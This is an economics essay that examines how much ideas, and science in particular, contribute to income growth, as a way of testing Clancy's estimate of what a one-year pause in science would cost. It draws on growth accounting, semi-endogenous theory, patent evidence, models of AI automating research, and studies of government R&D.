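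Human capital explains another 0.1 points. One extra year of schooling per decade at a 6% return would give 0.6 points, but Fernald and Jones use broader indexes of workforce quality, which also account for factors such as workers' ages. In the main version they use an index by the economist Dale Jorgenson and colleagues, which gives 0.4. In the other draft they use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which gives 0.3.

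The last 0.2 points come from employment, which Fernald and Jones handle better than Jones does. They explain growth in output per hour, while Jones explains growth in income per person and counts people with jobs. More people had jobs, but the Social Security Trustees report that the working week shrank by 0.20% a year, which is enough to cancel the whole gain. If hours worked per person barely changed, they can't explain any of the growth in income per person, and the 0.2 points should go back into TFP. That alone would raise Clancy's figure from 1.0% to 1.2%.

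Nearly all of the gap shows up in research intensity because Jones calculates it as the remainder. He fixes both θ and the growth of the workforce, so population growth contributes 0.3 points however much growth comes from ideas. Anything he subtracts elsewhere therefore reduces the contribution of research intensity by the same amount. Fernald and Jones instead estimate θ by dividing the 1.61% growth in ideas by the 4.2% annual growth in the number of researchers in the advanced countries, which gives 0.38.

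Since 1950, ideas have contributed somewhere between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points of growth a year, and Clancy's figure is at the bottom of that range. About 1.3 seems a better estimate of the average, since it allows for some improvement in the use of talent without counting extra jobs while ignoring shorter hours. The slowdown since 2003 is the best reason to stay closer to 1%. If Clancy used 1.6% and changed nothing else, a year without science would cost 0.4% of income instead of 0.25%.

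### Errors in the residual

Nobody observes ideas directly, so errors in measuring anything else change the estimate of how much ideas contributed to growth. If official statistics overstated inflation by 0.2 percentage points a year, real incomes would have grown 2.2% a year instead of 2.0%. People's schooling and jobs would be unchanged, so the entire difference would count as TFP growth.

Comparing people's pay may also overstate the return to schooling, because those who stay in school longer may be more able to begin with and would have earned more anyway. If the true return were 4% instead of 6%, schooling would contribute about 0.36 points, and nearly 0.2 points would move from schooling to ideas.

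The split between research intensity and population growth is even less reliable. Jones acknowledges that he has to work out two numbers (θ and the growth of research intensity) from one (the contribution of ideas). If θ were one half, research intensity and population growth would each contribute 0.5 points, but if θ were 1, population growth would account for the full point and research intensity for none.

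A good count of researchers would settle this, but economists disagree about whom to count. Most measured research and development takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers, and people who start new kinds of companies usually don't count as researchers. A count of American researchers also leaves out many of the people responsible for American growth, because Americans benefit from discoveries in Germany, Japan and China.

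The formula for θ also assumes that ideas have grown at a steady rate. This is a fair approximation over 70 years if ideas are getting harder to find as quickly as the economy-wide data suggest. In that case, Jones calculates, growth in an economy with a current rate of 2% and a long-run rate of 1% would fall halfway to the long-run rate in about 14 years. If ideas in general were getting harder to find more slowly, as they are for computer chips, this would take about 200 years, and the formula would describe the period since 1950 poorly.

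Clancy keeps both parts, so he doesn't need to resolve any of this to get his 1%. But the split affects how much of the 1% could last.

### Schooling also makes researchers

Growth accounting treats schooling and research as separate sources, but most researchers have been to college. Ekerdt and Wu report that graduates rose from about 10% of American workers in 1960 to 37% in 2017. Over the same period, the share of graduates who worked in research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%. The share of all workers in research grew only because a larger share of workers were graduates.

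Ekerdt and Wu argue that this expansion lowered the average ability of researchers. When few people went to college, those who did were unusually talented, and as colleges grew, they admitted less talented students. If so, a simple count of researchers overstates how much research effort has grown. It also makes ideas look harder to find than they are, because some of the fall in output per researcher comes from the decline in average ability.

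They estimate the size of the effect from pay. Earnings among researchers and other graduates became much more unequal after 1960, as expected if colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. They also followed individual graduates between 2010 and 2015. Before leaving, people who left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who only just choose research are less able than the average researcher. A model fitted to these facts implies that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the decline comes from the expansion of college.

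The effect on the accounts is large. Ekerdt and Wu take an example in which ideas grow 1.5% a year, the number of American researchers grows 2.6%, and the population grows 1%. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so effective research grows by only 1.4%:

| | Constant ability | Falling ability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective research | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| θ | 0.58 | about 1.08 |
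| Growth from a larger population | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Growth from research intensity, net of ability | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

The correction reduces research intensity's share of the growth in ideas from more than half to less than a third. The same correction would change Jones's split from 0.7 for research intensity and 0.3 for population growth to roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The total from ideas would still be 1.0.

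The weak point is the assumption that a wider range of ability explains the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates. Pay could also have become more unequal because employers started rewarding the best people more, in which case average ability fell by less. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, but point out that their model matches an independent estimate of how much the expansion of college lowered graduates' average ability and, with it, their pay advantage over other workers.

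In the supplement to a 2026 version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu estimate the decline at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021 and add evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the gap in citations could partly reflect experience, or the growing amount that a new inventor has to learn before contributing. Together, these results make a substantial decline in ability likely, though it could easily be less than half.

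The 0.5 points that Clancy subtracts for schooling cover only its effect on the productivity of ordinary work. Had college never expanded, the country would have lost those 0.5 points and also much of the growth in research, which the accounts list under ideas. We therefore can't use these figures to work out what growth would have been without the extra schooling. Clancy's comparison doesn't require that estimate, because a one-year pause in science would leave the number of graduates roughly the same.

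## Judging which sources of growth will last

Clancy's argument depends on new ideas adding 1% a year to incomes more than 70 years from now. To judge whether they will, we can ask what would make each source of past growth stop.

### What would stop each source

Growth in schooling has already slowed. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, according to Jones, but more recent generations seem to be getting slightly less. About 85% of young people finish high school and a third finish a four-year college, and both figures levelled off in the 1990s. The average worker's schooling keeps rising for a while after that, because retiring workers had less of it than their replacements. Once those workers have all retired, schooling will no longer add the half a percentage point to growth that it used to.

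Employment's contribution to growth has turned negative. The share of people with jobs can't pass 100%, and in practice children and retired people keep it well below that. In *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, Fernald (2016) expected hours worked to grow about 0.55% a year by the mid-2020s and the population about 0.75%. That would subtract 0.2 points a year from growth in income per person, as much as employment adds in Jones's accounts. This effect is also temporary, since it lasts only while the retired share of the population is rising.

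Better allocation of talent can't continue forever either. An employer who starts hiring women as lawyers gains from it once, and when everyone is in the job they do best, there is nothing left to gain. Nobody knows how close the United States is to that point, but research still seems far from it. Women were less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Félix Brouillette that removing the barriers they face could raise annual growth by up to 0.3 percentage points for a century.

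Research intensity is the hardest source to judge because it still has so much room to grow. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply that about 1.4% of American workers do research, and even if that share grew 2% a year, it would take a century to reach 10%. Spending has less room to grow. Jones reports that American investment in ideas, including software and entertainment, rose from around 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6% recently. That is also growth of roughly 2% a year, and another 90 years of it would take the share to more than a third of GDP. The share has to level off at some point, but we can't tell when from the arithmetic alone.

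Population has no such ceiling because it isn't a share of anything, but its growth is slowing. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, while a population needs just over two per woman to replace itself. In Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain, deaths already outnumber births.

### Why lasting growth depends on the number of researchers

Semi-endogenous growth theory combines these limits into one result. In the long run, schooling, employment and the use of talent all settle at constant levels and stop contributing, so income per person grows only as fast as ideas do. Ideas in turn grow θ times as fast as the number of researchers. Research intensity also levels off eventually, and the workforce can't keep growing faster than the population. This leaves:

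long-run growth in income per person = θ × population growth

Having more people should make each person richer, because everyone can share the same ideas. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and a larger population finds more of them.

If θ is one third and population grows 1% a year, long-run growth is about 0.3% a year. The other 0.7 percentage points of Clancy's 1% come from rising research intensity, so on this theory only about a third of his figure is permanent.

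Even 0.3% is an optimistic forecast, since it requires populations to grow 1% a year forever. The relevant population is that of all countries that produce ideas, not just the United States. If it grew at 0.14% a year, the rate CBO expects for the American population, long-run growth would be about 0.05%.

Clancy also needs to know how quickly growth would fall. Suppose that ideas add 1% a year today, θ is one third, and the share of people doing research stops rising now. The equation for ideas used in the growth accounts then gives these rates:

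| Population growth | Today | After 30 years | After 70 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.0% | 0.66% | 0.50% | 0.33% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.53% | 0.32% | 0 |
| −0.5% a year | 1.0% | 0.47% | 0.25% | 0 |

After 70 years, ideas would add half as much to growth as Clancy assumes if populations kept growing, and about a third as much if populations stayed constant. If science were still responsible for a quarter of that growth, a year without science would cost about 0.12% of income in the first case and 0.08% in the second, instead of 0.25%.

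In the last row, the number of researchers falls so fast that the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. New ideas would never make people more than 91% richer than they are today. Jones calls this the "empty planet" scenario, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

The table exaggerates the problem if θ is higher than one third. Jones mentions studies of migration to the United States and within Germany that put θ between 0.7 and 1.3, although some of the gains they measured may have come from activity moving between regions, which adds nothing for the country as a whole. With θ at 1 and a constant population, ideas would still add 0.59% a year after 70 years, but growth would eventually approach zero.

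### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

All of this depends on new ideas requiring more and more research. If they didn't, a constant number of researchers could keep productivity growing at a constant rate forever, and adding researchers would raise the growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues tested whether ideas are getting harder to find by comparing research effort with its results. The number of researchers working on computer chips has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. If ideas had stayed equally easy to find, chip density would have grown 18 times as fast, but its growth rate stayed the same.

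They found the same pattern in crops, in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in the records of individual firms. For the United States as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has had to double in that time, growing more than 5% a year, to keep economic growth constant. Jones's accounts put the growth of research effort at only 3% a year, and the difference shows how much these figures depend on how economists measure research.

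Ekerdt and Wu's work on falling ability suggests that simple counts of researchers exaggerate how fast ideas are getting harder to find. But falling ability could explain the chip figures only if the average researcher were many times less able than in the 1970s, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate a fall of about half for researchers in general. It seems safe to conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, but the rate is much less certain.

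### Forecasts that let old sources fade

Some forecasters have already reduced their estimates because schooling has slowed and the population is ageing. Fernald's calculation is the easiest to follow. From 1973 to 1995, output per hour grew 0.86% a year after subtracting the effect of a more skilled workforce. He assumes that this pace will continue:

| Step | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, with skills held constant | 0.86% |
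| + improvement in skills (it was 0.42% in 1973–95) | 0.20% |
| = output per hour | 1.06% |
| + hours worked | 0.55% |
| = total output | 1.61% |
| − population | 0.75% |
| = income per person | about 0.9% |

The paper's abstract describes the last figure as "well under 1 percent", which is a little more pessimistic than the calculation.

Dale Jorgenson and colleagues track the education and employment of each age group as it moves through the workforce. They expect schooling to gradually disappear as a source of growth. *Education, Participation, and the Revival of U.S. Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2016) projects that output per hour will grow 1.3% a year and total output 1.8%. Robert Gordon's productivity forecast, which Clancy cites, is 1.2%.

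These forecasts have been too low so far. Output per hour in the whole economy grew 1.80% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Social Security Trustees. The forecasters may still have been right about schooling, because the productivity growth they add to it is the more uncertain part of their calculations. Fernald cites a 90% confidence interval of 0% to 3.25% for average annual growth in output per hour over ten years. All of these forecasts fall within that range, as does the old trend.

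None of these forecasts comes close to 0.3%, because they assume that growth from schooling and employment will fade but that technology will keep improving at some recent pace. That assumption is reasonable for the decade or so they cover, but it means we can't learn much from their record about whether research will eventually run into the limits that semi-endogenous theory describes.

### Theories in which growth lasts longer, or fades differently

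In fully endogenous growth theory, research can sustain growth without a growing population. Paul Romer's 1990 model sets φ to 1, which makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant growth. But the number of researchers has risen enormously without a similar rise in growth.

Later versions avoid this by assuming that a larger population also makes a wider range of products. Researchers spread out across these products, so the number working on each one stays about the same, and each product keeps improving at about the same rate. A constant share of people in research can then sustain growth indefinitely. If this is right, Clancy's full 1% could last even after research intensity levels off.

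The findings on chips and corn are evidence against these versions too, because they concern individual products. Eighteen times as many researchers worked on chips, rather than spreading out over new products, and chips improved no faster. New products might begin with a fresh supply of easy ideas, which would help the theory, but the firm-level data suggest this hasn't been enough to stop research productivity from falling.

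Improvements in researchers' quality might substitute for growth in their number, but extra schooling raises quality only once. For quality to keep rising, each generation would have to learn faster in proportion to what its parents knew. Jones points out that if people did learn this way, rising schooling in the twentieth century would have made growth accelerate, and it didn't.

The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by the constant percentage usually assumed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains his argument. If an index of productivity stands at 100 and gains 1 point every year, growth is 1% today, 0.59% after 70 years and 0.5% after a century. The equation for ideas gives exactly this path when θ is 1 and the number of researchers is constant.

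Philippon finds only one break in the American series in 130 years, around 1930, when electricity had come into wide use. He also finds breaks in British income per person in the late 1600s and around 1830. Each break raised the amount added each year, so major technologies can still speed up growth for a time. Additive growth explains part of the recent slowdown in TFP but probably not most of it. Constant additions would have lowered growth from 1.1% a year in the 1990s to about 0.9% by the 2010s, but it fell to 0.6%.

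The choice between these theories matters less for Clancy's purposes than it might seem. After 70 years, ideas would still add 1% a year under fully endogenous growth. Additive growth gives about 0.6%, and the semi-endogenous paths range from about 0.25% to 0.6% if research intensity stops rising now. Clancy's figure is therefore at the top of the range unless new sources appear.

### Whether new sources will replace the old ones

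New sources of growth have appeared before. Growth stayed near 2% for 150 years even though schooling, women's employment and research intensity changed at different times and speeds. An economist in 1900 who listed the existing sources and predicted when each would run out would have badly underestimated growth in the twentieth century. Jones accepts that the recent trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years.

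This is a fair reason to distrust any forecast of 0.3% growth for the next few decades. It is a weaker reason over longer periods, because past luck may not continue and any new source of growth that is a share of something also has an upper limit. The argument is more convincing when the people making it can name the next source.

China and India are good candidates for sustaining growth. Each has about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and in 1970 both were too poor to contribute much to frontier research. By 2013–2016, Tsinghua University in Beijing was producing more of the most-cited papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than any other university. Jones considers what would happen if global development multiplied the number of researchers by three or seven. With θ at one third, income per person would end up 44% or 91% higher.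 If half of this gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that period.

China is already raising the growth rate of research employment. In the rich countries of the OECD, that rate fell from 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% between 2003 and 2018. Adding China and Russia raises the later figure to 3.0%, which is just enough to sustain 1% growth from ideas if θ is one third. Some Chinese research helps China catch up without advancing the frontier, but this share should shrink as China gets closer to it.

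Economic development in poorer countries and better use of women's talents could plausibly keep growth from ideas near 1% for much of this century. These are still level effects, so they can't sustain growth indefinitely, since the world will run out of countries that have yet to develop.

### AI as a substitute for researchers

AI could break the link between research and population, because firms can build computers much faster than families can raise children. Jones works out what this would do to growth in a simple model where people make all the goods and machines do some fraction a of research tasks. In the notation used here, his result is:

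long-run growth = population growth ÷ (1/θ − a)

When machines do no research, a is zero and this is the semi-endogenous result again. Automation adds a feedback loop. New ideas raise output, people spend part of the extra output on more research machines, and the machines find more ideas. If a reaches 1/θ, this loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth accelerates without limit. With population growth of 1%, long-run growth would be:

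| θ | No research automated | Half automated | All automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | keeps accelerating |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 6.0% | keeps accelerating |

The top row shows a surprisingly small effect. If ideas are as hard to find as the economy-wide data suggest, handing all research to machines would raise long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.50%. But in Ekerdt and Wu's example, correcting for the falling ability of researchers raised θ from 0.58 to about 1.08, which would be enough for growth to accelerate under full automation. The most dramatic claims about AI and growth therefore depend on θ, which economists have barely managed to measure.

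The simple model probably understates what AI could do, because its research machines never get better at research, while real chips and software both improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. The second works like population growth among automated researchers, since the same computers can then run more of them.

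A model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek includes several fields of research that help one another. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

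Nothing real can grow infinitely fast, so a result like this means that some limit outside the model would constrain growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either could slow the loop. There may also be a best possible technology. Jones suggests that machines would then reach it, after which the economy could grow only by building more machines.

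### The argument from bottlenecks

Many economists expect much slower growth, because work consists of tasks that depend on one another. A drug company that can design a thousand new molecules overnight still has to test them on patients. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included this dependence in a model of AI, which Jones (2025) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the model, σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that are hardest to improve limit how much progress on the others can raise output.

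Automation still helps in this model because people move to the tasks that machines can't do, so each of those tasks gets more workers. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, the effect is like growth in the number of researchers at a rate equal to that fraction divided by 1 − σ. If the fraction is 1% a year and σ is one half, automation is equivalent to 2% annual growth in researchers, the same amount that rising research intensity contributed in Jones's accounts. With population growth of 1%, ideas would keep growing at 1% a year, even if the share of people doing research stopped rising.

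The possibility that AI will automate research is probably the best argument for using Clancy's 1% in the distant future. But computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for decades, and growth didn't rise. Some of the past 1% may have come from that automation, in which case ideas are getting harder to find even faster than we would infer from the number of researchers alone. AI would then have to automate research faster than earlier technology did just to make up for the sources of growth that are running out.

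Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much bottlenecks might limit the gains. Suppose that machines could do a set of tasks infinitely well, and that firms currently spend a share s of GDP on those tasks. Output would then be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely good software would raise GDP by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that thinking tasks that someone could do remotely on a computer account for a third of GDP. Perfectly automating all of them would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, raise it by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The calculation assumes nothing else changes, so it leaves out any other inventions these machines might make.

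Their full model allows for those inventions. Machines help find ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run it with two assumptions about how quickly machines improve:

| Machines improve as fast as in | Growth in income |
|---|---|
| American private business since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| The computer industry | nearly 10% a year by 2040, infinite around 2060 |

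In the private business version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. The computer version leads to infinite income only if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

Their estimates of past automation are uncertain. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The long-run results are also extremely sensitive. In the private business version, growth approaches 19% in the very long run, but it would fall to 9% if the feedback were about 5% weaker, and to zero if the population did not grow.

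In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Davidson and his co-authors also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The two sides largely agree that a few unautomated tasks can hold back a whole economy, but disagree about how long it will take to automate them.

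Estimates for the next decade vary for similar reasons. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and got 0.7 points. The lower figure would hardly change a forecast, while the higher one would replace all the growth that rising research intensity used to contribute.

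### What AI's research results show so far

AI systems can now do research that once required rare talent. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Results like these are good evidence that machines can take over a growing share of research tasks, so it is hard to argue that discovery will always depend on the number of people.

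Mathematical proofs produced by AI are much weaker evidence about growth in the whole economy. Mathematics is unusually easy to automate because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Most of the research that raises incomes also involves building things, testing them and persuading people to use them. We can't tell from a proof how quickly machines will take over that work, or how much the remaining human tasks will slow progress.

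The productivity figures don't show a clear sign of AI research either, since nonfarm output per hour grew 2.1% in 2025, close to the long-run average. The effect could still be large, because electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Repeating the work of Bloom and colleagues would provide better evidence. If doubling the density of chips or raising crop yields began to take less research spending, AI would be making ideas easier to find in fields that matter for incomes.

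Bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of essential tasks, but someone who wants to cause harm may need to breach only one point in a system, for example by hacking a virology laboratory. If so, the engineered pandemics in Clancy's model could become possible while ideas are still raising incomes by only about 1% a year.

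## Estimating how much technological progress depends on science

Clancy's 1% covers all technological progress, and much of that happens inside companies. For example, a carmaker can design a lighter engine using physics that has been in textbooks for a century. A policy that affects only science, such as a better way of choosing which grants to fund, doesn't change this kind of engineering. Clancy therefore has to split the 1% again, into progress that needs new science and progress that would happen without it. His assumption that a year without science would reduce the 1% by a quarter is based on this split.

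Nobody can directly observe the share of technological progress that depends on science. Clancy uses a survey of research managers, citations in patents, and statistical studies of productivity, which give very different estimates.

### Surveys and patents

In a 1994 survey, research managers at major corporations estimated that about 20% of their projects depended on public research. Managers often know why a project started, information that databases don't record. But counting projects doesn't measure their value, and a manager may not know that a supplier's component began as a university experiment. The survey also leaves out science that companies do themselves, and it is more than 30 years old.

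Patents provide a much larger sample. They cite earlier work, and about 26% of US patents in 2018 cited a scientific article directly. Others are linked to an article indirectly, through a chain of one or more other patents. About 61% of patents from 1975 to 2015 had a direct or indirect link. The true figure is probably higher, because the data omit citations made by patents granted before 1975 and so miss any links that run through those patents.

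The average number of articles cited per patent has risen from almost none in 1980 to about four, as Clancy reports in *how useful is science*. This may be because technology has come to rely more on science, or simply because articles have become easier to find.

A citation doesn't prove that an invention needed the science. Inventors sometimes cite related work they didn't use, and some discoveries only speed up an invention that would have happened anyway. Inventors might also depend heavily on a small part of science and ignore the rest, a possibility Clancy raises in *More Science Leads to More Innovation*. More funding for the ignored part would then do little for technology.

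Counting patents also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major drug. Economists estimate a patent's value from how much the owner's share price moves in the days around the grant. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) summarises a study by Monika Schnitzer and Martin Watzinger of 1.2 million patents filed between 1980 and 2010. Patents that cited science were worth $39.8 million on average, 50% more than the $26.4 million average for the others. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between industries. Clancy relies on a later paper in which Schnitzer, Watzinger and a co-author compare otherwise similar patents and find a difference of 26%.

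*Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege 2019) finds that patents citing better science are worth more, while those citing low-ranked science are worth about as much as patents with no direct link to science. A policy that expanded mediocre research might therefore increase growth much less than the average effect of science suggests.

### Statistical evidence from manufacturing

Adams (1990), a study that Clancy cites, compares publicly funded research with later TFP growth in manufacturing industries:

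| Period | TFP growth | Growth attributed to science | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–66 | 1.1% | 0.63 to 1.5 points | 57–136% |
| 1966–73 | 0.6% | 0.55 to 0.56 points | 92–93% |

A share above 100% is possible if something else was lowering productivity at the same time, but more likely the estimate includes growth that had other causes. Industries that use a lot of science also tend to employ skilled people and do a lot of their own research, and a correlation can't easily separate these effects.

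This approach has one advantage over patents because it can pick up benefits that never appear in a citation. But Clancy gives the results little weight because the data are old and the statistical methods are outdated. He knows of no direct update.

### How Clancy reaches 25%

Clancy divides technological progress according to its link with science, then estimates how much of each part a one-year pause would remove:

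| Link to science | Share of the value of progress | Lost in a one-year pause | Effect on total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% | 50% | −15% |
| Indirect | 50% | 20% | −10% |
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **−25%** |

This is why growth falls from 1% to 0.75% in his slow year.

The 30% figure is based mostly on measurements. Clancy assumes that 24% of patents cite science directly and that these patents are worth 25% more than the average patent, which gives 24% × 1.25 = 30%. But the studies compare them with patents that don't cite science. Correcting for this gives a share of 28%, or 32% with the larger premium of 50%. Either correction changes the final answer by only about one percentage point.

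The 50% is partly a judgement. It implies that about three quarters of patents have some link to science, compared with 61% in the data. Clancy thinks the data miss many links and expects technology to rely more on science in future. If we used 61% instead of three quarters, the indirect group would be 37% of the total and the pause would remove about 22% of progress.

The two loss rates rest entirely on judgement. Clancy says he chose the 50% "a bit arbitrarily", and he gives no data for the 20% either. If both were half as large, the pause would remove 12.5% of progress, and if both were twice as large, it would remove 50%. Reasonable disagreement about the loss rates could therefore change the result fourfold, while better patent data could move it by a few percentage points.

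### A short pause and a permanent stop

Half of the progress that rests directly on science could survive a year without new science, because developers could still draw on earlier discoveries. For example, a company developing a drug from a protein that biologists discovered five years ago could keep making improvements, though these would probably be less useful than those that new discoveries would have allowed.

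Clancy also assumes that many worthwhile scientific ideas go unexplored because researchers move on to newer ones, and that people would return to this backlog during a pause. If science stopped permanently, the backlog would run out, and he believes growth would eventually slow dramatically. A ten-year pause would probably reduce technological progress by more than ten times as much as a one-year pause, so we can't scale up the 25% to longer pauses.

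Jones and Summers's version of the pause has no backlog, because every project happens a year late. If a pause in science alone worked the same way, everything directly or indirectly linked to science would be delayed, and the pause would remove 80% of a year's progress.

The two answers differ because Clancy assumes engineers can fill the gap with older science. They surely could for a while, but an invention that needs a particular discovery has to wait for it. If most inventions are like that, the 25% estimate is too low. However, even a 25% loss would shrink over time if researchers caught up after the pause, as they do in Davidson's model.

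### When the loss arrives

Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to affect productivity in a rich country. Studies that compare research funding with later productivity in related industries support this figure, and so do citations from patents to articles. Jones and Summers report that the average patent application comes only six years after the articles it cites, but the full delay is longer because many discoveries lead to further research before anyone finds a use for them, and inventions take time to become widely used products.

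The average person in the world waits much longer. Clancy adds 54 years for new technology to spread, which he gets from two comparisons:

- **Income:** World income per person has been about 67 years behind the American level and a little over 50 years behind the German and British levels. Weighting these by how much research the United States and the European Union fund gives about 60 years.
- **Health:** World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019, which the United States had reached by 1976. Over the last half-century, the average lag in life expectancy was about 48 years.

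Halfway between 60 and 48 is 54, and adding the first 20 years gives 74.

The income comparison probably overstates the delay, because people can be poor for reasons other than a lack of technology. Someone can own a mobile phone and still earn a tenth of the average American income. Comin and Mestieri (2014), whom Clancy also cites, followed individual technologies and found an average lag of 44 years, which would reduce the total to 64. The lag may not be shrinking, because new technologies now reach poorer countries sooner but may take longer to spread within those countries.

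Clancy's model also puts the entire loss in a single year. In reality, Americans would start to lose income after about 20 years, and people elsewhere would at many later dates. The average delay still matters because it applies only to the benefits of science, while an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks.

### Government research budgets and productivity

Changes in government research budgets offer a way to test the 25% figure. Comparing spending with growth isn't enough, because governments may cut research during a slump or fund a technology that already looks promising. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) therefore examine why each budget changed.

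They examined the money that Congress approved for research at five agencies between 1947 and 2019: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They found 257 significant changes and read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to work out the motive for each. They excluded the 46 changes motivated by short-term economic trouble, such as a recession or an oil shock. Most of the rest had longer-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

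Fieldhouse and Mertens then tracked business TFP for 15 years after each change. They controlled for earlier productivity, private research, share prices and other signs that growth was about to change anyway. After an increase in nondefense research funding, TFP hardly moved for several years and then rose gradually, and the effect was statistically clear after 8 to 15 years. The number of researchers and the value of new patents rose earlier, as we would expect if the money was producing inventions.

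They measure the results against R&D capital, which is past R&D spending minus an allowance for outdated research. A budget increase that raised the government's R&D capital by 1% eventually raised TFP by about 0.2%. Some of this increase came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the following years. The research itself raised TFP by about 0.11%.

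From these estimates, they calculate how much nondefense government research has contributed to growth:

| Period | Business TFP growth | Part due to nondefense government research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98% | 0.48 points | 24% |
| 1970–89 | 0.98% | 0.25 points | 26% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15% | 0.19 points | 17% |
| 2010–21 | 0.87% | 0.19 points | 22% |

The average share is about a fifth, close to Clancy's quarter, but the two figures measure different things. Only 34 cents of each nondefense research dollar goes to basic research, so the fifth includes a lot of work that Clancy wouldn't call science. It also leaves out science that companies and other countries pay for. It treats defense research as contributing nothing, although Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates are too imprecise to show whether that research helps or harms productivity. The agreement with Clancy is encouraging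 but may be partly coincidence.

The result also depends on the space race. Excluding NASA's budgets from the data leaves the estimated effect about the same size but much less certain, and excluding the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the statistical evidence marginal.

Other recent studies reach similar conclusions. Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) concluded from data on individual companies that falling government research explains about a third of the postwar slowdown in TFP growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at a fifth to a quarter. Gazzani and colleagues (2025) found that publicly funded patents contributed most to other innovation when funded by NIH or NSF, both of which fund a lot of basic research. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) estimate that fully funding the research increases in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by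 0.2–0.4% after seven years or more.

### Whether research goes out of date

We can also use Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates to roughly estimate the effect of a one-year pause. They follow official statistics in assuming that government R&D capital loses about 16% of its value each year. A year without government nondefense research would therefore shrink government nondefense R&D capital by about 16%. Each 1% fall in that capital lowers TFP by about 0.06%, so TFP would end up about 1% lower.

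That is four times Clancy's 0.25%, but once spending resumed, the gap would close by 16% a year, leaving about 0.17% after ten years and almost nothing after 20. The losses would add up to about 6% of one year's output. Clancy's smaller gap never closes, so its losses reach the same total after about 25 years and keep accumulating.

Jones and Summers give a good reason to think the gains last. Calculus is still useful more than 300 years after its invention. When a better program replaces an older one, the older one's contribution doesn't disappear, because the new program's improvement adds to it. An invention can stop earning money for its owner long before society stops benefiting from the idea.

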